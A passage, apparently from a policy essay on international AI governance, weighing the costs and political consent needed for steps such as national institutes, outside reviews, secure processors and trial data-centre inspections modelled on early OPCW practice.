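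The need for consent rises much more steeply than cost from one step to the next. A binding inspectorate might cost no more than a handful of national institutes, but it depends on two governments that have not agreed to anything similar. Extra money is therefore most likely to produce results in the first four steps, which a willing government or small group can begin without those two governments. Outside reviews, which would resemble existing aviation audits, become worthwhile once there are national authorities to review.

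These steps need not follow a strict order, because some take years of preparation. Unless someone funds the research beforehand, secure processors and a data centre that rival states could trust will not be ready when a crisis makes leaders willing to sign an agreement. If that crisis never comes, the research may still help governments inspect companies at home. Funding it is a gamble, but the sums are small compared with the harm of finding out too late that nobody can check an agreement.

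Governments can also practise inspections without a treaty. Two of them could invite each other's experts to a single data centre to count chips, test cameras and find out which information a company can withhold without defeating the inspection. Chemical companies learned much the same from trial inspections several years before the OPCW had any inspectors.
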